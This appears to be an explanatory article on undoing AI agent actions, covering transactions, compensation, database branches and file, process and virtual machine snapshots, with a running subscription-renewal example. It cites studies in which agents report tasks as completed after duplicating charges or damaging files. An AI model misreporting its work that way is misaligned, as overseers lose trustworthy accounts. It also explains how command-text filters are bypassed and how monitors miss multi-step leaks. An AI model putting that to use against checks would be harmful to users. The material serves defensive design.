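# Rollback, compensation and irreversible side effects of AI agent actions

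## What it takes to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as editing a file or sending a message, that other software carries out. Some of those actions turn out to be wrong, for example because the model misread the request, a web page contained a hostile instruction, or a network failure stopped the work halfway. Undoing such an action means restoring the affected files, records and accounts to their earlier condition or, where that is impossible, counteracting the damage with another action.

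Most of the techniques are older than agents. Databases have long let a program abandon a half-finished set of changes, and administrators have long saved copies of machines before risky work. With agents, a language model picks the steps, sometimes hundreds in a row, and nobody can reliably predict them. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for building undo into the software that runs agents, and several research groups published working systems in 2026. The ability is still uncommon in the literature. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, coded 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27. (Their corpus is research on memory and persistence, so the figure does not measure how many commercial products offer undo.)

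### Tool calls, replies and effects

A language model produces text and cannot write to a disk or move money by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the application first gives the model a list of available tools and the form their inputs take. The model then emits a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Other software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model uses it to choose the next step. A tool call's effect is any lasting change it makes in the world, such as a newly written file. A call that only reads a file has no effect.

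The agent sees only the reply to its request, not the effect itself, and the reply can be missing or misleading. If a payment provider charges a card and the connection drops before the confirmation gets back, the agent receives a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. A reply of "success" doesn't guarantee that the action happened only once, because a faulty network layer can deliver one request twice and return a single, ordinary confirmation.

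*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents under both kinds of fault. The test environment simulated six services, including billing and mail, and kept a ledger of what each service did. Li compared this ledger with the agents' final reports. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect.

A tool call can still take effect after the caller stops waiting for it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a caller whose request times out should send a cancellation and stop waiting. But the cancellation may arrive after the server has finished the work, and the server may then ignore it.

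On a single computer, too, an agent's reply may not match what it did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%. People tend to publish striking failures, so these reports are weak evidence of how often agents damage files. But the finding suggests that an undo mechanism should keep its own record of effects, since an agent's account will often omit the change that needs undoing.

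### A subscription renewal

Suppose a company's agent renews a customer's yearly subscription with four tool calls. It edits a configuration file to keep the service on, updates the customer's row in the company's own database, charges the customer's card $1,200 through a payment provider, and emails a receipt. An hour later, an employee discovers that the customer had cancelled the week before.

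How much of an agent's action a company can undo depends on the system boundary, which separates the state that the recovery mechanism can restore by itself from everything else.

| Tool call | What changes | Side of the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the configuration file | A file on the company's server | Inside |
| Update the customer's row | A record in the company's database | Inside |
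| Charge $1,200 | Accounts at the payment provider and the banks | Outside |
| Email the receipt | The customer's mailbox, and what the customer has read | Outside |

The charge and the email are external effects. A mailbox is stored data, just as a database is, but the company can overwrite its own database row and can't write to the customer's mailbox. Patil and colleagues likewise note that undo is feasible in a file system or database where the software has full administrative rights, and harder in a service such as Gmail, where it does not. Preparation can make some additional actions undoable. For example, before an agent deletes an email, the software that runs it can save a local copy to restore from.

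Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- Something must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action must already have the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The configuration file meets all three conditions if someone kept the old version, the agent can still write to the file, and no outsider has noticed the change. For the charge, even a perfect log can satisfy only the first condition, because the company cannot write to the bank's ledger and the bank has already acted on the payment.

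An agent's permission to take an action doesn't mean the action can be undone. A company that lets an agent send email may be unable to recall one sent by mistake.

### Agent state and world state

"Rolling back an agent" can mean two different operations. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides a running agent's state into an epistemic part (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) and a world part (the changes its actions have made outside it). The epistemic part is text that the model takes as input, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point, and the model then continues as though the later steps had never happened. The world part can be only partly restored, and how much depends on which actions the agent took.

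In the renewal, cutting the context back to the original request is quick but does not reverse the $1,200 charge. It also removes the agent's record of the charge, so the agent may make it again. Many agent frameworks offer checkpoints, which save an agent's progress so that it can resume after a failure, and these have the same weakness. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that such a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not undo an email, a booking or an update to a remote service.

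Zhai and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that what it takes to reverse a step depends on the action, not on the agent's intelligence. For example, a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email. Their proof follows almost entirely from how they define their classes of action, so it is more a careful working-out of those definitions than a discovery about agents. The result also applies only after the action has happened. Beforehand, a better planner can avoid the need for some reversals by checking for a cancellation before charging the card and sending the receipt last.

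The claim that agent state can always be rolled back holds only for the context of a single session. Many agents also write notes to a long-term memory. According to Ding and colleagues, deleting an item there typically edits one copy, while summaries computed earlier still contain the information. If the renewal agent has noted "customer renewed for another year" and a later summary includes the note, cutting back the original conversation leaves the false information in place. Long-term memory is therefore more like a database and needs its own recovery mechanism.

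### Commit, rollback, snapshot and compensation

An effect commits when it becomes durable or visible to others and can no longer be rolled back automatically. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for a system that sits between a model and its tools. By this definition, an edit to the configuration file commits when the system moves it from a private working copy to the live server, and the receipt commits when the system hands it to the mail service.

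Rollback restores an earlier state by discarding or reversing recorded changes. In the database PostgreSQL, a program can open a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together) and then issue ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT to cancel every update in the group. If the program doesn't open a transaction first, PostgreSQL commits each successful statement immediately, so an agent that updates a customer's row this way can't roll the update back.

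A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state that can be restored later. The company might copy the server's whole configuration directory before the agent starts and restore it if the renewal goes wrong. This works without a list of what the agent changed, which is useful when an agent runs programs whose behaviour nobody has examined.

Compensation is a new action that counteracts a committed one without erasing it. A $1,200 refund compensates for a $1,200 charge, but both entries stay on the customer's statement. Li applies this distinction when grading agents, counting a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it.

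### Restore, compensate, delay or refuse

A system can handle a possible mistake in four ways. It can restore the earlier state of a file or database row. It can compensate for the action, for example by issuing a refund. It can delay the action, for example by holding a receipt in a queue until the other steps have passed their checks. Or it can refuse the action, by blocking the call or never giving the agent the tool. Patil and colleagues recommend this last kind of confinement for actions that can't be undone. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

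Restoring and compensating let the agent act at once and deal with mistakes afterwards. Delaying or refusing an action prevents the effect but hinders the agent's work. An agent whose email is waiting in a queue must continue without knowing whether it will be delivered, and an agent without a payment tool cannot renew anything.

Real tasks need a mixture of reversing some actions and delaying others. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. Their system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the existing reservations in reverse order and discards the unsent email. The hotel may still keep a cancellation fee, which no later step in the program recovers.

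*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. A task commits only if its result satisfies the required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates the agent's actions. Under the paper's formal definition, this leaves no invalid side effects. Elsewhere, the paper limits the guarantee to *recoverable* effects, and a real system can provide only this limited guarantee. For example, if a check fails after the renewal agent has sent a receipt and the customer has read it, no rollback or refund can undo the reading.

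### Why undo matters for safety

Undo reduces the harm from an agent's mistakes. It also changes the evidence available to a checker, meaning the person, fixed set of rules or second model that decides whether an agent's action may stand. Without undo, the checker must decide before the action runs, based on the text of the request.

The text of a command can be a poor guide to its effects. Coding agents often run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and many products filter these by matching their text against patterns. Zhong and colleagues found such filters failing in 52 of their 290 reports. A rule against the delete command "rm" does not stop a short Python script that deletes the same file. A routine command can also have harmful effects that its text does not show. When an agent builds a program from source code, a malicious component can read the user's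 login keys during the build, but the person approving the command sees only a build instruction. Users also tire of frequent approval requests and start approving everything.

If an agent's action can be undone, people can inspect what it did after it runs, then keep or discard the result. Patil and colleagues argued in 2024 that people would often find this easier than judging code in advance, though they conceded that many applications could not accept the risk of running it first.

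Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic version, *Tether*, at Google DeepMind. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so changes do not reach the real files. It records the command's requests to the operating system and intercepts outgoing network traffic. It then checks the observed behaviour against a set of rules and either commits the changes and forwards the traffic or discards both. On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other.

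Tether can block access to databases and background services, but it does not track in detail what happens inside them. It also cannot detect a harmful action that breaks no system-level rule. In the renewal, it could closely examine the edit to the configuration file, but not the change to the customer's database row.

A checker that sees the result of one action can still miss harm that depends on earlier actions. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and runs the same upload command again. The two uploads look identical as commands and as operations, but the second leaks the inventory because of the copy made in between. Chen and colleagues state the general problem formally. Let *H* be the full history of an agent's actions, and let π(*H*) be the part a given checker observes. If a harmful history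 *H* and a harmless history *H′* satisfy π(*H*) = π(*H′*), the checker cannot reliably tell them apart. A filter on command text observes very little. Running the command in a disposable layer also reveals its actual effects, and a record of earlier steps shows where the data came from.

All of this works best inside the system boundary. The $1,200 charge changes accounts that the company does not control, so a checker cannot inspect the result before the charge commits. It can hold the request and examine the exact amount and card, which are better evidence than the agent's description of its plan. But it still has to predict whether the provider will accept the charge and how the customer will respond.

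## Database transactions and branches

The customer's row is the easiest part of the renewal to undo, because the agent can update it inside a transaction. Databases have offered transactions since the 1970s, but they were designed for programs that finish in milliseconds. An agent may work on one task for minutes or hours, and much of the recent research examines the problems that arise when transactions last that long.

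### The ACID properties

Engineers describe what a transaction guarantees with four properties, abbreviated to ACID:

- Atomicity: either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. If the agent updates the customer's row and adds an invoice, a crash between the two steps leaves neither change behind.
- Consistency: a committed transaction leaves the database obeying its declared rules, for example that every invoice belongs to an existing customer.
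- Isolation: transactions that run at the same time do not disturb each other. Under the strictest setting, serialisability, the result matches what some order of running them one at a time would have produced.
- Durability: once the database has confirmed a commit, the changes survive a crash.

Consistency covers only the rules that someone has written into the database. Renewing a cancelled subscription breaks no rule about invoices, so an ACID-compliant database will commit it. For agents, the rules also change from task to task. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding task, where the rule might be that the program must compile and pass its tests. Often nothing checks this until the agents have finished and merged their work.

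### How a database undoes a change

Most databases keep a write-ahead log, a file to which they append a record of every change. In the classic design, a record holds the transaction's number, the location of the change, the old value and the new value. The database must write this record to disk before it overwrites the stored data, and it confirms a commit only after a commit record is also on disk.

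When a program issues ROLLBACK, the database reads that transaction's log records from last to first and restores each old value. After a crash, it first reapplies any logged changes that had not yet reached the data files, so committed work survives. It then makes an undo pass, reversing every transaction that has no commit record. It also logs these reversals, so a second crash during recovery does no harm.

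Suppose the agent's software updates the subscription row inside a transaction and, before committing, looks for the customer in a table of cancellation requests:

| Step | What the log gains | Paid-until date inside the transaction | Date that everyone else reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEGIN | Start of transaction 71 | 31 Dec 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 |
| UPDATE the row | 71: old value 31 Dec 2026, new value 31 Dec 2027 | 31 Dec 2027 | 31 Dec 2026 |
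| Check finds last week's cancellation | Nothing | 31 Dec 2027 | 31 Dec 2026 |
| ROLLBACK | 71: value restored to 31 Dec 2026; 71 aborted | (transaction over) | 31 Dec 2026 |

The last column relies on multiversion storage, which many databases use. An update creates a new version of the row and keeps the old one, so other users can read the old version without waiting. PostgreSQL has no undo pass. It leaves the old version in place, marks transaction 71 as aborted, and ignores the version that 71 wrote until a clean-up process removes it.

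If the check had come after COMMIT, ROLLBACK would have done nothing. For the same reason, the company can't use ROLLBACK when an employee notices the mistake an hour later.

A savepoint is a named point inside a transaction that a program can roll back to without undoing the whole transaction. The agent might correct the customer's postal address, set a savepoint, and then change the paid-until date. When the check fails, rolling back to the savepoint undoes the date change but keeps the corrected address, which the program can still commit.

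To return to an earlier savepoint, a program has to discard everything it did afterwards, so an agent cannot keep two alternatives side by side and compare them. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested savepoints on five simulated agent workloads. They were the fastest mechanism compared, but could run only the two workloads in which the agent discards each attempt before starting the next.

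### Why an agent's task is too long for one transaction

Opening a transaction when the agent starts and committing when it finishes is simple, but it can block other transactions until the agent is done. To keep transactions isolated, a database typically locks a row when a transaction writes to it and holds the lock until commit or rollback. Any other transaction that needs to write to that row has to wait.

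If an agent makes 40 tool calls of 5 seconds each in one transaction, and the first call updates a running total of the month's renewals, the agent locks that total for about 200 seconds. If other programs try to write to the total 3 times a second, about 600 writes are waiting by the time the agent commits. Multiversion storage lets other programs read the total without waiting, but the database must keep old row versions for as long as the transaction might need them, so a long transaction delays clean-up across the database.

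Optimistic concurrency control removes the waiting by running transactions without locks. Each transaction keeps its writes in a private buffer and records what it has read. At commit, the database checks whether anyone has changed those data in the meantime. If not, it installs the writes; otherwise the transaction aborts and starts again. This works well for the customer's own row, which hardly anyone else touches, and it would catch a cancellation that arrived while the agent was working. It doesn't work for the running total, because the 600 other writes commit without delay and the agent's check fails. The same thing happens during the retry, which takes another 200 seconds.

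*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on agents, using ten pairs of office and server-administration tasks designed to make the two agents in each pair conflict. The baseline was running the agents one after the other. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as the baseline and produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, because agents read widely when they start and each soon held a read lock on something the other needed to change. Optimistic control ran at 0.93 times the baseline speed and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because each abort threw away minutes of model output. These task pairs are close to the worst case, and agents whose work rarely overlaps would lose much less.

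Without any control, the agents ran fast, but only 13% of trials ended in a correct state. In one run, agent A repaired services that were running a faulty software image while agent B made a test copy of one of them. B read the image name before A repaired that service, and A listed the services before B's copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image.

Lyu and colleagues' own method notifies an agent when something it has read changes and leaves it to the agent to repair the affected steps. This ran 1.4 times as fast as the baseline, but in 5 of 100 trials the agent wrongly judged that the change did not matter. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, favors locks when wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to collaborate. In Khan's version, an agent that fails to get a lock drops the operation instead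 of waiting, so in an editing task the reviewing agent's changes were lost in every session.

A simpler approach for a task like the renewal is to keep the model's work outside the transaction. The agent works for its 200 seconds with no transaction open. Its software then opens one for a few milliseconds, checks that the facts the agent relied on still hold, writes, and commits. It should check only those facts. If the decision depended on the customer not having cancelled, the software can ignore changes to the running total and add 1 to its current value.

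A longer task can commit in stages. In Sun and colleagues' system for data analysis, each cycle of exploring data, running code and validating the result either commits or is retried, and a failed attempt leaves nothing in the agent's workspace or memory. On 104 data-science tasks, the system scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for the coding agent Claude Code using the same model. With a second model, the gap shrank to 3.2 points. In one of the six subject areas, letting failed steps stay in the workspace and memory cut the score from 90.0% to 78.3%, so leftovers do seem to mislead an agent later on. The experiments measured the quality of answers but not the overhead of a rollback.

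Committing in stages means the task as a whole is no longer atomic. If the fifth stage fails, the first four have already committed and ROLLBACK cannot undo them, which is the problem sagas address.

### Two-phase commit

A transaction normally covers one database. If the renewal has to update a subscription database and a separate billing database, one could commit and the other fail. Two-phase commit prevents this by having a coordinator collect a promise from every participant before any of them commits:

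1. The coordinator sends each participant a "prepare" message.
2. Each participant does its part of the work, writes enough to its log to be able to finish or reverse it later, and votes yes or no. After a yes vote it may no longer back out by itself, even if it crashes and restarts.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator records the decision in its own log and sends "commit". If any vote is no, or fails to arrive in time, it sends "roll back".
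4. The participants carry out the decision, release their locks and send an acknowledgement.

If the coordinator fails between steps 2 and 3, a participant that has voted yes can neither commit nor roll back, and it keeps its locks until the coordinator returns.

The protocol works only if every participant has a prepare step, in which it promises an effect without yet producing it. Authorising a card payment is close to such a step. In an example from *SafePar* (2026), a paper on monitoring the small services that make up larger applications, an online store asks its payment service to authorise a charge and its inventory service to hold the item, and completes the order only after both succeed. In the renewal, the provider could likewise authorise the $1,200 while the database prepares the row. But an authorisation is a weaker promise than a yes vote, because it expires if the company waits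 too long.

Most web services have a "send" or "create" operation but no earlier step that prepares the action and waits for a decision. An ordinary mail service, for example, cannot promise to deliver a receipt and then wait to be told whether to send it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that software sitting above such tools cannot guarantee that several irreversible effects either all happen or none happen, however it orders the calls. If the software crashes between two calls, only the first effect will have happened.

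An agent's software has no standard way to find out which tools have a prepare step. Trofimov and Novikov collected descriptions of 98,291 tools that public servers offer through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol defines four yes-or-no labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but none of them covers preparing or committing. A tool can still offer a prepare step through its own inputs, but developers then have to learn how each tool does it.

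Mraz and colleagues want outside services to change so that a write stays tentative until the caller confirms it. They don't say how long a service should hold a tentative write for an agent that takes hours. Legitimate work will fail if the limit is short, but abandoned writes will pile up if it is long.

### Database branches

A branch is a separate, writable version of a database that starts from a chosen state. An agent can change the branch while the live database stays in use, and deleting the branch undoes the agent's work. According to *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a paper on a small database that runs inside a web browser, an agent without branches has to either copy the whole database, reconcile changes from a scratch table by hand, or maintain its own undo log.

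Copy-on-write lets a database create a branch quickly and with little extra storage. A new branch holds only references to the data it shares with its parent, and the database stores a separate copy of a piece of data only when one side changes it. In *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), branching a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and about 300 kilobytes, while a full copy took 115 seconds and 34 gigabytes.

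Agents appear to use branches far more than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, but it does not explain how these figures were obtained.

Existing products struggle with this load. Ang, Durand and colleagues gave six systems two hours for each of their five workloads, and none completed all five. The two strongest had opposite weaknesses. Neon gives every branch its own computing resources, so reads stay fast, but it took 25 times as long as its rival Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt keeps all branches in one process and creates them almost instantly, but its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. In a search that called for 1,000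 steps, each on a new branch, Neon finished 33 and Dolt 170. (Neon ran as a hosted service with a cap of 20 live branches and Dolt on the researchers' own machine, so part of the difference comes from the network and the cap.)

The benchmark did not time merging, which is how an agent's accepted changes get back into the live database. Gou and colleagues did, on their 100 GB table:

| Rows changed on the branch | Built-in merge | Same merge written by hand in SQL |
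| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.35 s | 322 s |
| 10,000 | 0.97 s | 413 s |
| 100,000 | 7.95 s | 443 s |
| 1,000,000 | 16.13 s | 471 s |

The built-in merge reads only what changed since the branch began, while the handwritten version compares entire tables. These timings are for a table with a primary key (a column that identifies each row). Without one, merging a million changed rows took 69 seconds. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the database.

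Even a fast merge can lose information. Git4Data detects conflicts row by row, and the user chooses in advance whether the merge should stop at a conflict, keep the live row or keep the branch's row. If the renewal agent changes the paid-until date on a branch while the customer's cancellation changes the status column in the same live row, Git4Data reports a conflict even though the two changes affect different columns. Keeping the branch's row would erase the cancellation, so the right choice here is to keep the live row and drop the renewal.

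If the company records cancellations in a separate table, the result is worse. The changes affect different rows, so the merge finds no conflict and the live database ends up with both a cancellation and a renewal. Gou and colleagues list this kind of clash as an open problem. A practical safeguard is to repeat the cancellation check against the live data when merging, instead of relying on the agent's earlier check on its branch.

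### Point-in-time recovery

If the employee finds the mistake an hour after the commit, an administrator can use point-in-time recovery. The administrator restores a full backup and replays the saved log up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the renewal. This works even if nobody knows which rows the agent changed.

Restoring a whole database to the moment before an agent's bad write removes that write, but it also removes everything anyone else committed after that moment. If the database receives 3 writes a second, going back an hour discards about 10,800 writes to undo one. Companies therefore tend to reserve a full restore for disasters, such as an agent deleting a whole table.

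The better way to repair a single row is to restore the old state into a separate copy, look up the earlier value, and write it to the live database in a new transaction. Some systems make the copy unnecessary. Gou and colleagues' database lets users query a table as it stood at any moment in roughly the past day, and Neon can start a branch from a past state. Whoever makes the repair still has to check whether the row has changed again since the unwanted update, because writing the old value back would overwrite that later change too.

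Recovery depends on the database still having its old versions and logs. These take up space, so operators delete them after a set period, and they can't be used to reverse a mistake discovered after that.

### What a database rollback leaves untouched

A rollback reverses only what the database has logged, but a single request can also have effects outside the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent sends one request to a web service, which then starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and updates the database. Rolling back the database undoes only the database update.

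Effects can also escape a transaction through database triggers. A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically when certain data change. Most triggers only modify other rows, and those changes roll back with the rest of the transaction. But developers can write triggers that call other services. If the company has a trigger that requests a "thank you for renewing" email whenever a paid-until date changes, the request may go out as soon as the agent updates the row. If the check then fails, ROLLBACK restores the date but does not recall an email that has already been sent.

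Other programs normally cannot read new values until the transaction commits, so exported rows are mainly a problem after a commit. If a nightly job copies the renewed subscription into the accounting department's spreadsheet, restoring the database does not change the spreadsheet. The company has to find every such copy and correct it separately.

People and programs may also have acted on what they read. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier that responds to an offer before the buyer withdraws it. The withdrawal does not reverse what the supplier has done. In the renewal, a support worker might look up the row and assure the customer that the service runs until the end of 2027, and the customer would still believe this after the date was corrected.

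An agent can read its own database changes before they commit. If an update renewing a subscription is rolled back, the agent's context still contains the message that the update succeeded, and the agent may carry on as though the subscription were renewed. Programs the agent has started can also hold outdated information. Ang, Huang and colleagues describe an agent that switches to a different database branch while its Python session still holds the old branch's table structure.

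Mraz and colleagues conclude that files, databases and services have to return to the same logical point together. They propose giving each task an identifier that accompanies every call it makes, so that one instruction could reverse all the task's effects. This would need the cooperation of every service the agent uses. Until such a scheme exists, software that rolls back a database should at least notify the agent.

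## File and virtual machine snapshots

The configuration file in the renewal is not in a database, so ROLLBACK cannot restore it. Restoring a snapshot can bring the file back and also remove scripts, packages and temporary files that the agent left behind. Snapshots range from copies of a few project files to copies of a whole machine's disk and memory. Restoring a wider snapshot undoes more of the agent's changes, but it also discards more of the work that other people and programs have done since the snapshot was taken.

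### Version-control checkpoints

Programmers use Git, a version-control system, to record successive versions of a folder. Git stores each distinct file once, so a version in which only one file changed adds little more than the size of that file. Software that runs an agent can save its own checkpoints in a separate, hidden Git repository without changing the user's repository.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that records the agent's working folder around every model call and tool call. To roll back, the system compares the current folder with the chosen version, deletes files that the older version lacks, and restores the rest. Because it compares whole folders rather than relying on a list of edits, it also reverses changes that shell commands made.

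AgentRewind leaves password files and other secrets as they are, deletes caches, and does not record empty folders or most file permissions. If the working folder is a Git repository, AgentRewind restores the files but not the project's Git history, so it cannot recover old versions that the agent erased. It also cannot restore anything outside the folder, such as system-wide packages, databases and running programs.

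Git is fast enough for occasional use. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to save or restore a folder with Git at 0.1 to 1 second, depending on the number of files. A plain copy of the folder can take 10 seconds.

### Checkpoints built into coding agents

Many coding agents now make checkpoints automatically. Their makers' documentation shows large differences in coverage, especially for shell commands.

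Anthropic's Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt. According to Anthropic, the checkpoint covers changes the agent makes with its own file editing tools, but not changes it makes to files through the shell or edits by most subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). Rewinding to a checkpoint also skips symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

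In the renewal, whether the user can undo a mistake depends on how the agent made it. If the agent changes the configuration file with its editing tool, the user can rewind the change. If it makes the same change with "sed -i", a shell command for replacing text, rewinding normally does not undo it. Anthropic notes an exception for files that an editing tool also modified during the session.

Two other command-line agents, Tabnine and Qwen Code, save the whole project in a hidden Git repository. They also record the conversation and the tool call that was about to run. According to Qwen Code's *Checkpointing* guide, a restore returns all project files to the snapshot and then proposes the tool call again. Restoring the whole project also reverses changes that shell commands made inside it.

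Replit hosts the user's whole development environment, so it can save more than the files and the conversation. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* also lists installed packages and the contents of the project's database as part of what is saved.

| Product | Files covered | Reverses shell changes? | What else it can restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Those changed with its editing tools | Normally not | Conversation |
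| Tabnine and Qwen Code command-line agents | All project files | Yes, inside the project | Conversation and pending tool call |
| Replit | All project files and installed packages | Yes, inside the project | Conversation and database |

When several people or agents share a project, restoring a snapshot that covers more files can also undo the others' work. Cursor tracks its agent's changes, not a person's manual edits, but *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports user complaints that Cursor's undo also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

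### Copy-on-write file systems

Copy-on-write, which lets databases create branches without copying all their data, also works for files. The Linux file system OverlayFS puts a writable layer on top of a read-only one. When a program first changes a file, OverlayFS copies it to the upper layer and applies the change there. When a program deletes a file, OverlayFS adds a marker that hides the original. Discarding the upper layer undoes all these changes at once, including changes to files that nobody knew the agent had touched.

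*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which gives each of an agent's attempts its own writable layer. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the original folder held 100 files or 10,000. For a 1 MB change, merging the branch into the original took 2.1 milliseconds and discarding it took 0.9. BranchFS read files at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 without it, though a mode that reads unmodified files directly reached 7,236. These delays would be small compared with the 0.1 to 10 seconds an agent typically waits for each reply from its model.

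BranchFS avoids merge conflicts by making the original folder read-only while branches exist. Once one branch commits, the system invalidates the others because they started from a state that is now out of date. This suits an agent that tries three fixes for one bug and keeps whichever passes the tests, but it works less well on a live server, where nobody else could edit the configuration folder while the agent was working. BranchFS also can't combine useful changes from two branches.

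OverlayFS copies a whole file even if the agent changes one byte, which takes a lot of time and storage for a large database file. It also fixes its layers when the system mounts the folder and cannot rearrange them while programs have files open. DeltaBox, a system by Dong and colleagues, copies only the 4 KB blocks that change and can rearrange layers while files are open. To make a checkpoint, it freezes the current upper layer and puts an empty one on top. To restore, it switches back to an earlier stack of layers. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file system, so each new layer needs little storage.

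Some implementations are slower. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that its file snapshots add about 1.8 seconds per operation, a 14.5% overhead.

A layer catches only writes that go through it. In BranchFS, a symbolic link to an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file, so an agent that writes through the link changes the original. Network requests and messages to other programs also bypass the layer.

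A system can save further time by not checkpointing after every step. Zhong and colleagues describe Crab, which monitors a command's effects on the operating system and takes a file snapshot only when needed. They point out that neither Crab nor DeltaBox shows the user what each command changed. Without that information, a person may be able to return to any step but not know which one to choose.

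### Process checkpoints

Restoring a file does not change what running programs have already read from it. Suppose the renewal agent edits the configuration file and restarts the customer's service, which loads the new settings into memory. Even after the old file is restored, the service keeps using the new settings until someone restarts it.

A process checkpoint saves a running program, including its memory, its open files and the point it has reached. The standard Linux tool for this is CRIU, which writes these to disk and later rebuilds the program from them. Dong and colleagues report that a CRIU checkpoint takes 0.1 to 1 second, even when it saves only what has changed. Memory changes much more than files do, and the average step in their tests altered about 12% of it.

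DeltaBox is faster because it usually restores the program from memory rather than from disk. After an action, it has the operating system duplicate the agent's process and keeps the duplicate frozen. The two share memory until one writes to it. To restore, DeltaBox makes a new duplicate of the frozen process, which takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. It also saves a CRIU copy in the background so that it can drop the frozen process when memory runs short. Restoring from that copy takes 9.29 milliseconds.

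The fast method works only for single-threaded programs. It also cannot safely duplicate an open network connection, so a separate program has to hold the agent's connection to its language model.

The saved files and the saved process must come from the same moment. If a system restores only the files, the process still has contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If it restores only the process, the process continues with files that have changed since the checkpoint. DeltaBox therefore saves both between two agent actions, and when restoring, it switches to the saved files before it lets the process run.

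*Planarian* (2026) adds remote state to the same checkpoint. In its example, an agent installs packages, saves a checkpoint, and then creates a file and updates a database. Rollback removes the file and reverses the database update but keeps the packages. The system boundary now includes a database that Planarian can restore, but it still excludes the customer's bank.

### Virtual machine snapshots

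A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and many companies run agents inside one. A full snapshot saves the machine's memory, processor state and disk, so restoring the snapshot brings back every program and file together. Snapshots in Firecracker, a widely used virtual machine system, include the memory but not the disk, which must be saved separately.

Dong and colleagues compared the main methods. They measured the values in the last three rows of this table on their own machines, using E2B and CubeSandbox, which run agents in virtual machines.

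| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git | Project files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Copy-on-write snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Files | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| Firecracker | Memory and running programs | 0.2–2 s | 120–700 ms |
| E2B | Files, memory and running programs | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Files, memory and running programs | 840 ms | 644 ms |
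| DeltaBox | Files, memory and running programs | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

These tests favour DeltaBox because the agents searched for solutions by constantly going back and trying again. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with the other systems, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox. An agent that makes one checkpoint before a risky step would hardly benefit from the extra speed.

Dong and colleagues also tested a method without process checkpoints, which copies the files back, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions. A restore took 14.2 seconds, with 4% of that time spent copying files and 51% repeating actions. Repeating actions is also dangerous outside a test environment. If one of them was the $1,200 charge, the restore could charge the customer again.

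*Returning to Development States* (2026) concludes that full snapshots are often unnecessary for coding. When an agent's progress consists of file edits, saving those edits or starting again often works just as well. Full snapshots are more useful when the progress is in databases, running services or installed packages. The harder problem is telling which saved states hold useful progress and which are dead ends.

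When an agent operates a desktop by clicking and typing, much of the state lies outside files, for example in open windows and half-completed forms. *TClone* (2026) copies a live desktop environment so that the agent can work in the copy while a person continues in the original. The agent can try several sequences of clicks from the same starting point, and the system merges the successful one into the person's workspace.

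### When memory and world disagree

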